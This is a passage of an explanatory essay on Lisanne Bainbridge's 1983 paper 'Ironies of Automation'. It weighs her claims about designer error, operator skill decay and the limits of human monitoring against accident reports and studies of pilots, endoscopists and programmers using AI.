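# Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983): the argument and the evidence for it

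## What did Bainbridge say goes wrong when designers automate a plant?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems of the people who run it, even though engineers automate largely to eliminate those problems. Machines take over the routine work, and a person stays on to do what the machines cannot, mostly when something goes wrong. That person must then handle the hardest parts of the job without the routine work that used to prepare them. Researchers on automation still widely cite the five-page paper, which appeared in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. It mainly discusses process plants, which are factories or power stations where temperatures, pressures and flows must stay at target values, but Bainbridge also takes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

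### Running a plant by hand

In a simple imaginary plant, liquid flows into a tank, a steam coil heats it, and it leaves for the next stage, which needs it at 80 °C. The operator, the person responsible for running the plant, reads a thermometer and turns a steam valve. If the liquid is too cold, the operator opens the valve, waits, checks the temperature again and corrects. This cycle of acting, watching the result and adjusting is called feedback control. Because the tank takes minutes to warm, an impatient operator opens the valve too far, overshoots, then closes it too far, and the temperature swings above and below 80 °C.

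An operator who knows how the tank responds can skip most of the waiting to see what each adjustment does. If a colder feed needs another quarter-turn of the valve, the operator makes that turn once and leaves the valve alone. Engineers call this open-loop control. Bainbridge cites several studies, from a 1974 volume edited by Edwards and Lees, that compared experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators got there smoothly with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced operators made the output oscillate around the target.

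An automatic controller handles feedback by itself, continuously measuring the temperature, comparing it with the target and moving the valve. Plants are seldom automated all at once. Bainbridge notes that engineers may automate normal running and shut-down but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. She says that how well control works, whether automatic or manual, depends on how predictably the process behaves.

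### Where the paper came from

Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who had spent years studying how process operators think. In 1966 she co-wrote a study of a boiler control room (cited in Bainbridge, 1978, *The Process Controller*). Later, at the University of Reading, she used records of what people said while they controlled a process to study, among other topics, how they predict events and what "mental picture" of the process they carry (Bainbridge, 1974, *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*).

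This approach was unusual at the time. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title, describes how earlier researchers had modelled the operator much as they modelled the machinery. One wrote in 1967 that the idea of man as a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own errors by feedback, had gained some acceptance. Bainbridge instead wanted models of what operators know and how they decide.

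Bainbridge first presented the paper as a talk in September 1982, at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, and revised it for *Automatica* the following May. Three years before the talk, an accident damaged a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and investigators named operator errors among the causes. According to Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether. He reads Bainbridge as one of the writers who explained why that would make matters worse. His reading is plausible, but Bainbridge never mentions the accident.

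Bainbridge reviews other people's findings and reasons from them, and does not report an experiment. The only case she offers from her own knowledge is an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

### What she meant by an irony

Bainbridge begins by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her example of a paradox is that an automated system is still a system of people and machines. It draws on a 1975 observation by K. S. Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them.

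An irony also requires someone whose expectation fails, and in this paper that is usually the designer. Bainbridge describes the "classic" aim of automation as replacing human control, planning and problem solving with automatic devices and computers. She says designers may view the operator as unreliable and inefficient, someone to eliminate from the system. Her wording ("may be") is cautious, and she offers no survey to show how many designers held this view. She argues that a designer who acts on it will be surprised twice, because designers also make mistakes and the operator remains in the system.

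### Designers make errors too

Bainbridge wrote that designer errors "can be a major source of operating problems." For example, if the designer of the tank specifies the wrong alarm limit, the mistake has no effect until the tank overheats, when it becomes a problem for the control room. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish because the numbers are hard to interpret. Staff may report some types of error more readily than others, and people may disagree about where an error began.

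In *Design Errors in Nuclear Power Plant* (1974), a report from the Danish research centre Risø, J. R. Taylor had already attributed about 22 percent of the safety-related occurrences reported at light-water reactors in 1971 to design errors. In one of his samples, 21 of 37 design errors were found only once the plant was in operation. Serious incidents also involved design errors more often than equipment failures, though Taylor warned that reporting habits could explain part of that difference.

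One of Taylor's cases shows how people can disagree about the origin of a failure. In 1970, while an American reactor was heating up, hot water passed through a bed of resin that cleans the coolant, and the resin broke down. An alarm should have alerted the operator and a trip should have stopped the pump, but both depended on a recorder's electrical contacts, which worked only when the recorder's door was open. An investigator could blame whoever let the hot water through, the procedure that allowed it, or the recorder. The plant changed both the circuit and the procedure. Taylor thought the incident might have come from poor communication between engineers of different specialities.

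Later surveys give both much higher and much lower shares. Kidam and Hurme (2012), in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, examined 284 accidents involving major equipment and found at least one design error in 224 of them, or 79 percent. Using a definition from Taylor, they counted a design error wherever the accident report recommended a change to the process or its operating procedures. That rule depends heavily on hindsight, since any sensible improvement recommended after an accident counts as an earlier design error. The share depends just as much on whether one counts accidents or causes. Most of the accidents had several causes, and in an earlier study Kidam and Hurme found that design made up about 25 percent of all contributing causes.

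The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked more narrowly at control system failures in *Out of control* (2003), which retains an analysis of 34 incidents first published in 1995. According to a trade report, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of the incidents, design and implementation of 15 percent, and operation and maintenance of another 15 percent. Changes after commissioning and faulty installation accounted for the rest. These findings are close to Bainbridge's point because control systems are the kind of equipment that replaces operators. But the sample is small, and HSE wrote the booklet to draw attention to technical causes, so the percentages can't be generalized to all plant accidents.

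The lowest estimate comes from Safe Work Australia, which studied 639 workplace deaths involving machinery, plant and powered tools between 2006 and 2011. Of the 523 deaths where it could judge the role of design, unsafe design caused or clearly contributed to 63 (12 percent) and possibly contributed to another 125 (24 percent). Powered tools are very different from a chemical works, so the gap between 12 and 79 percent reflects different samples as well as different counting rules.

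All of these figures support Bainbridge's modest claim that designer errors can be a major source of trouble. None of the surveys compares automated plants with manual ones, so they can't establish the stronger claim that automation merely moves error from the operator to the designer. The reluctance she complained of has also persisted. Kidam and Hurme found that design firms were still unwilling to discuss their errors, for legal reasons and to protect their image.

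### The tasks nobody could automate

In the tank example, the designer installs one controller for temperature, another for level, and an automatic shut-down for overheating. The operator is left with the jobs the designer could not write rules for, which have nothing else in common. Scale builds up on the steam coil at an unpredictable rate, a thermometer can drift until it reads 80 when the liquid is at 90, and a supplier occasionally sends a feed that foams. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and adds that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. For instance, the designer may not have provided a display that shows how badly the coil has scaled up.

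While the plant runs automatically, these odd jobs are monitoring and taking over. The operator checks that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, calls a more experienced colleague or takes control. Taking control means steadying the process by hand and working out what has gone wrong in order to decide whether to shut the plant down or recover.

The drifting thermometer is an example. The panel shows the desired 80, but the reading is false, and the controller is responding to it as designed. The operator has to suspect a fault from some other sign, perhaps unusual steam use, then override the controller and hold the temperature without a reliable thermometer. By then the operator has spent hours on the kind of monitoring that people do badly and, on Bainbridge's account, is out of practice and has no up-to-date picture of the process.

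Bainbridge supports this point with reasoning and cites no count of the tasks left to operators in real plants. Her argument applies to designers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. A designer who planned the operator's job from the start could avoid much of the difficulty, and a plant with no operator would avoid all of it. Bainbridge did not expect plants to run without operators, because she thought that automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth and that the public may refuse to accept high-risk systems with no human involvement.

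### Why not give each the work it does best?

Engineers already had a principled method for dividing the work, the Fitts list, named after the American psychologist Paul Fitts. It sets out what people do better and what machines do better, and the designer assigns each task accordingly. At the tank, the controller would hold the temperature and the person would diagnose faults.

Bainbridge thought this was no longer sufficient, and credited the criticism to W. B. Rouse and to Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*. The list treats tasks as if they were separable. It leaves out how the person and the computer are to work together, and how the operator is to keep the skill and motivation for the remaining tasks. Bainbridge wrote that taking over the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. For example, an operator who can tell that the tank's thermometer is wrong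 probably learned to do so by keeping the temperature steady, the task that the list assigns to the computer.

She also disputed an entry in Fitts lists that credits people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually where a machine's would collapse. Bainbridge advised against building this quality into computers because a gradual failure is hard for someone monitoring the system to notice. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Wiener and Curry gave the example of a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so unobtrusively at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic that the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

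### What Wiener and Curry had already seen

Much of this was already known in aviation. In 1980, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA described how accident reports tempt designers to "automate human error out of the system", and questioned whether anyone could. NASA issued their paper as a memorandum that June, and the journal *Ergonomics* published it in October.

Their best case is a Swift Aire Nord 262 that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. The aircraft had a device that senses a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air, partly to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller of a healthy right engine. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific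 with loss of life.

Wiener and Curry did not oppose automation, and they credited a device that warns pilots of approaching ground with dramatically reducing collisions with terrain, despite its false alarms. They also came close to Bainbridge's point about designers when they discussed an accident at Denver in 1976. A false stall warning led a crew to abandon a take-off at about 150 knots, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Wiener and Curry remarked that if the decision had been automatic, it would have rested with "some distant software designer".

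Wiener and Curry, whom Bainbridge cites repeatedly, had already raised many of these problems as questions for research, such as how quickly manual skills deteriorate and whether periodic practice can prevent it. Bainbridge explained why the problems arise, using what psychologists knew about the skill and memory of process operators, and applied her explanations to automated control in general. Strauch notes that Wiener and Curry's paper mixes broad concerns with specific ones, such as crews keying in wrong data, while hers covers only the broad ones and names no accidents.

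The two papers also differ on how fundamental the problem is. Wiener and Curry asked designers to proceed carefully and gave them guidelines. Bainbridge also made suggestions, but she thought the problem lay in the classic arrangement itself, because it leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone already running the process from moment to moment.

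## Why does an operator who rarely acts lose the ability to take over?

Bainbridge argued that people who monitor an automatic system lack three things they would have if they ran it by hand: practised manual control skills, ready knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date understanding of what it is doing. The skills and knowledge fade with disuse, and a newcomer may never acquire them. Even a skilled operator lacks the up-to-date understanding when taking over after a period of monitoring.

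### Losing the touch

Good manual control depends on timing and on gain, the size of the correction an operator makes for a given error. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially gain and timing. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the process like a beginner and make it oscillate.

A small calculation illustrates why (it is an invented example, not one from her paper). Suppose the liquid in the heated tank is 10 degrees too hot. The operator corrects it at regular intervals, but the thermometer reading is always one interval old. If e(t) is the error at interval t and k is the gain, then

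e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1)

If the error is 10 degrees at two successive intervals, then with k = 0.25 it falls smoothly to 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9. With k = 1, the operator tries to remove the whole error shown on the gauge each time, and the error runs 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on indefinitely. This happens because the gauge still shows 10 degrees too hot when the tank reaches its target, so the operator cools the tank again.

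With the delayed reading, gains between 0.25 and 1 overshoot but eventually settle, and gains above 1 make the swings grow. If the reading were up to date, a gain of 1 would remove the error in one step. The right gain therefore depends on the delay, which operators learn by handling the real plant.

An operator who is out of practice also has trouble interpreting the result of a correction. If the temperature swings afterward, the plant may be faulty or the correction may have been too large, and the gauge looks the same either way. Having to undo earlier corrections adds to the workload. Bainbridge pointed out that people usually take over when something is already wrong, so the process needs unusual actions and the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

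She cited no study of experts who had lost their touch, and inferred the loss from the differences between experienced and inexperienced operators.

### The Crown Princess

On 18 July 2006 the cruise ship *Crown Princess* left Port Canaveral, Florida, with 4,545 people aboard. About an hour later, as the ship gathered speed in shallow water, its heading began to wander under the autopilot. The captain handed control to the second officer and left the bridge four minutes later. Soon the second officer saw the rate-of-turn indicator show a fast turn to port, switched off the autopilot and took the wheel.

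*Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2008) reconstructs the next minute from the ship's data recorder. The officer meant to turn to starboard but turned to port. Over the next 40 seconds he swung the wheel to starboard, to port, to starboard and back to port, by as much as 45 degrees. The rudders could move only about 3 degrees a second, so they lagged behind the wheel, and the ship responded later still. At one point a colleague warned him that the rudders were 10 degrees to port when he had already turned the wheel to starboard. His turns to port briefly slowed the heeling, so they seemed to work, but overall they increased it. Fifty-two seconds after he took over, the ship was leaning 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously.

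The officer was making large corrections to a system that responded late, as happens in the tank example when the gain is too high. But the accident is poor evidence that disuse causes the problem. He had recently served on a ship in Alaskan waters, where crews mostly steered by hand, and the NTSB concluded that no deficiency in his training or background could explain his steering. Elsewhere it said that he lacked emergency ship-handling skills, which ordinary steering may not teach.

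He also took over a ship that was already behaving strangely. A study commissioned by the autopilot's manufacturer concluded that the autopilot could not have coped with how such a ship handles at high speed in shallow water. This fits Bainbridge's point that operators tend to have to take over when control is unusually hard.

### Knowledge that needs practice

An operator who faces an unfamiliar fault has to invent a strategy for dealing with it. Bainbridge described how operators who teach themselves to run a plant work out what to try from a set of propositions about how the process might behave. In the tank, for instance, an operator who knows that scale on the steam coil slows heating can guess why the valve is open further than usual.

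Bainbridge saw two obstacles for an operator who only monitors the machine. First, how efficiently people recall knowledge depends on how often they use it. She asked readers to consider a school subject they had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into. They will not remember much either, because nothing in their work prompts them to retrieve it.

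The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run the same plants by hand. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If she was right, a newly automated plant can look safer than it is while its original operators still work there. She offered no data on this, and a test would have to follow a plant through a change of staff.

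### The picture in the operator's head

An operator with perfect skill and knowledge still needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage" and distinguished it from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number. It consists mainly of conclusions the operator has already drawn, such as predictions, decisions and planned actions, with few raw readings. At the tank, it might include the expectation that a colder feed will arrive in ten minutes and the intention to open the valve just before.

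Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act at once doesn't have that time, and has to decide on minimal information. Even an operator who has restored rusty skills through practice still needs to find out what has been happening in the process that day.

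For that reason, Bainbridge made the choice between human and automatic response depend largely on how much time a failure allows.

| Situation | Bainbridge's choice |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | The operator works out what is happening and shuts down by hand |
| The failure is fast, but leaves time for a drilled reaction | Practised manual responses "buy time"; if there are too many actions, automate some of them |
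| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |
| A reliable automatic response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable | Do not build the process |

Bainbridge's example of a failure within seconds is a pressurized water reactor. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand would be no help, because the fault would come without warning. Nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight, but its crew usually has longer to respond. Drilled responses cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has foreseen.

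The *Crown Princess* probably belongs in the table's third row. Fifty-two seconds was too little time to diagnose how shallow water was affecting an autopilot, but enough to carry out a simple drill. The NTSB thought the officer should have put the wheel amidships and slowed the ship, and it recommended recurrent training in such emergencies.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's claims because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with all the automation off.

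The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. On the arrival, for example, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by raw instruments, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The researchers found no significant effect of automation on performance in that phase.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one of the 16 completed the task without any of the errors on the researchers' list, though 15 could still tune the old radio-navigation equipment. The serious errors came when pilots failed to check the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next. Casner and colleagues regard this as the decay of a cognitive skill. It also resembles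 a failure of working storage, since the pilots lacked a current picture of the flight.

When the researchers gave pilots false instrument readings, nearly all said something was wrong, but many did not resolve the problem. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

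The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and no earlier scores for these 16, so it measured how well they flew but not how much ability they had lost. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts more often wandered from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and suggested that following the automation closely might preserve the skill. But the sample was small and the researchers did not experimentally control the pilots' attention, so it is just as possible that inattentive pilots navigate badly for other reasons.

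A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is better evidence of forgetting. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, while their memory for procedures had declined significantly. But they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline crews fly constantly and leave much of the work to automation.

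A larger study seems to contradict the reassuring result on hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand from raw instruments. They grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. Long-haul crews, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

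The teams disagree partly because they measured error differently. Casner and colleagues counted a deviation only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot could weave a good deal within those limits and still count as competent. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged the deviations themselves, so they could detect weaving.

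An earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), used both kinds of measure on the same flights. It compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Twenty of the captains and 28 of the first officers met the pass-or-fail limits of the licence test, but on a continuous measure of error the captains strayed more than twice as far as the first officers, both sideways and vertically. Most of the captains could therefore pass a coarse test even though their fine control was much worse. The captains were also 20 years older on average and were flying a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

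Seven captains failed even the coarse test, and *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for the US airline licence when they flew basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Casner and colleagues also relied on volunteers, who Haslbeck and colleagues suspect were better than average.

On balance, the evidence supports Bainbridge's narrower claim. People who once mastered basic control keep it fairly well through long disuse, and the refinements decline first. But these experimenters all measured how far the aircraft strayed, and none directly measured the gain and timing of a pilot's corrections.

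A report from one airline describes something closer to the oscillation she predicted. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the training specialist Sunjoo Advani told a conference that 25 to 30 percent of the airline's pilots began applying significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. He did not compare them with earlier pilots, so the habit may have nothing to do with automation.

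### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

The best-known study of skill loss from AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after.

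The share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost a skill. The study was observational, and Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, partway through the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI was introduced, at 25.3 percent, though that difference was not statistically significant. A change in the patients or the workload could explain why detection fell both with and without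 the AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

The timing also fits poorly with a theory of skill decay. These doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average and still did about half of their examinations without AI. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much in so short a period, but that argument also applies to changes caused by AI. Their explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability.

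Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned that factors other than AI might have influenced the Polish result (quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against a loss of skill, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls it a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a reason to run the randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, but until someone runs them it is weak evidence of lost skill.

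### Programmers who never learned

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers must measure the same people before and after they use automation, whereas showing that people fail to learn a skill requires comparing learners who have help with learners who don't. Bainbridge's worry about later generations is about failure to learn, and the evidence on AI is stronger for that than for skill loss.

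In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant, which used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15 percent of the total (the paper gives 17 percent), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest in debugging, which people need to find mistakes in a machine's code.

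Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference to errors, which programmers without AI ran into more often and had to resolve alone. That is close to the practice with feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. But participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more eager to learn.

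Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts or whether the AI group would catch up at work. Most participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group missed out on learning one library, not on learning to program. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but did not test any.

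Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the learner. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may already have been struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice suggested AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of elite contests. The researchers think these contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

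None of these studies follows people long enough to test Bainbridge's fear about a whole generation of operators. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of how people use AI run to millions of observations but do not measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants. All 16 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had practised hand-flying thoroughly when they were young, and the researchers warned that their reassuring result might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut that training back.

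## Why can people not reliably watch a machine that rarely fails?

Bainbridge gave two separate reasons. The first is that people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. The second is that even an operator who never tired could not check the decisions of a machine that decides faster and better than they do. A rest break helps a tired operator, but it doesn't help one who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.

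### The half-hour limit

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied the problem in the 1940s at the Royal Air Force's request. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

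Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

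"Impossible" is therefore too strong, since people still caught at least half the signals at the end of a long watch. But a plant operator may get only one chance to catch a fault, and few managers would accept a safeguard that fails a quarter of the time. Faults in a good plant are also far rarer than 30 an hour. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2 to 36 percent, and people detected a smaller proportion of the targets when targets were rare. Nobody can extrapolate precisely from that to one fault a year. Some real faults are easier to catch because they stay visible. A rising temperature still shows on the gauge when the operator next looks, whereas Mackworth's double step was over in a moment.

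Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, while Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they become less able to tell a signal from the background. *The vigilance decrement* raises a simpler possibility, that people look away or daydream. A clearer display would help if observers can't make out the signal, but not if they have stopped looking.

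Bainbridge was right that motivation does not solve the problem. Urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. A plant can therefore arrange shifts so that nobody watches for more than half an hour without a break. Feedback is harder to provide, because an operator who sees no faults gets no score. A common suggestion was to add artificial signals. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, since the operator would stop trusting it.

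### Who notices that the alarm has failed?

If people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to detect them. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working. A high-temperature alarm on the heated tank is silent if its contact is broken, just as a working alarm is when the temperature is normal. The alarm in Taylor's reactor incident had this kind of fault, since it worked only if a recorder's door was open. The operator is unlikely to find such a fault, because people do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.

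Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary, but then someone has to know that the second alarm works. Engineers can avoid an endless chain of alarms by triggering each one on a schedule, so that nobody has to watch it continuously, but these tests find only the failures they were designed to find.

Managers traditionally required operators to keep a log so that they would stay attentive. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For example, an operator can log readings of 80, 80, 80 and 86 without asking whether 86 is too high.

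In a plant with many control loops, operators need alarms to locate a fault quickly, but adding more alarms can make this harder because one fault can set off several. If the pump feeding the tank stops, alarms for low flow, low level and high temperature may all sound within a minute, and the operator has to work out which one points to the cause. Bainbridge thought a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people, and wanted some form of automatic analysis to sort the alarms.

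### Checking a better decision-maker

Designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "a more serious irony", and it would remain even if the operator never tired.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. If designers can fully specify a decision, she argued, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more variables into account and apply the criteria more exactly. An operator therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator and the computer disagree.

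The argument is weak where it assumes that checking a decision means making it again, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is easy. The tank operator does not need to recalculate every movement of the valve, because a second thermometer shows whether the liquid is at 80 °C.

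To make such checks, the operator must know what a correct result looks like. Bainbridge noted that this is difficult in batch processes, where the correct temperatures and pressures change over time, and that it takes special training or displays. Some decisions also can't be checked against a second measurement. For example, if a computer shuts down a plant to prevent an accident, the operator may never learn whether the accident would have happened.

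Her argument also applies only to checks in real time. An engineer can go through yesterday's records slowly and find a faulty rule before it does more damage. This review helps with errors that recur or that people can undo, but it comes too late to stop a tank from boiling over.

A second computer could keep pace with the first. If each missed one fault in 100 and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one fault in 10,000. But two computers built to the same mistaken specification may well make the same mistake, and inadequate specification was the most common primary cause of the control failures that HSE analysed. The operator would also have to judge whether the second computer was working, which is the same problem as with the failed alarm.

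The operator is sometimes the better judge. If the tank's thermometer has drifted, an operator who hears the liquid boiling has information that the controller lacks. Bainbridge makes a strong argument against asking people to verify a fast computer step by step, but a weaker one against asking them to check its results. She partly allowed for such checks when she said people could judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable.

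Bainbridge said that when operators have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who doubts a decision can't trace the steps back to the point of disagreement. Checking takes effort even when operators can follow the computer. She cited a 1980 talk by A. R. Ephrath about a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

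### Faults that automatic control hides

Even an attentive and competent operator needs a visible sign of trouble. Suppose scale slowly builds up on the tank's steam coil. The controller opens the valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays at 80 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, and the temperature starts to fall. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. She wanted the automatic system to monitor unusual movements as well, which at the tank would mean an alarm on the valve's position. The risk of hidden failures is one reason for her rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

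A similar thing happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747SP on 19 February 1985, as it cruised at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people aboard. The outer engine on the right wing lost power, and the uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot turned the control wheel further to the left, from about 7 degrees to its limit of 22.9 degrees in a little over a minute. The wings stayed almost level until the wheel reached that limit.

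The aircraft was still losing speed and began to roll to the right while the captain concentrated on the airspeed. Sixty-seven seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, he disconnected it to lower the nose faster and regain speed. By then the aircraft was banking 64 degrees to the right. It rolled over and dived into cloud, and he did not stabilize it until it had fallen to about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

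The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot hid the problem at first, but the instrument right beside the airspeed indicator then showed a growing bank for most of the last minute, and the captain missed it.

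The accident is weaker evidence for a limit on attention. The crew had been in the air for nearly ten hours, and it was past the captain's usual bedtime, but the NTSB found that the facts did not support boredom or fatigue as an explanation for his performance. The board thought he would probably have been more alert to the problem if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the growing corrections himself.

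### Do people at the controls notice more?

Early experiments give that idea only partial support. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, had five student pilots either steer a cursor after a moving target or watch an autopilot do it. Occasionally the cursor began to respond differently to the controls, and the students had six seconds to pull a trigger.

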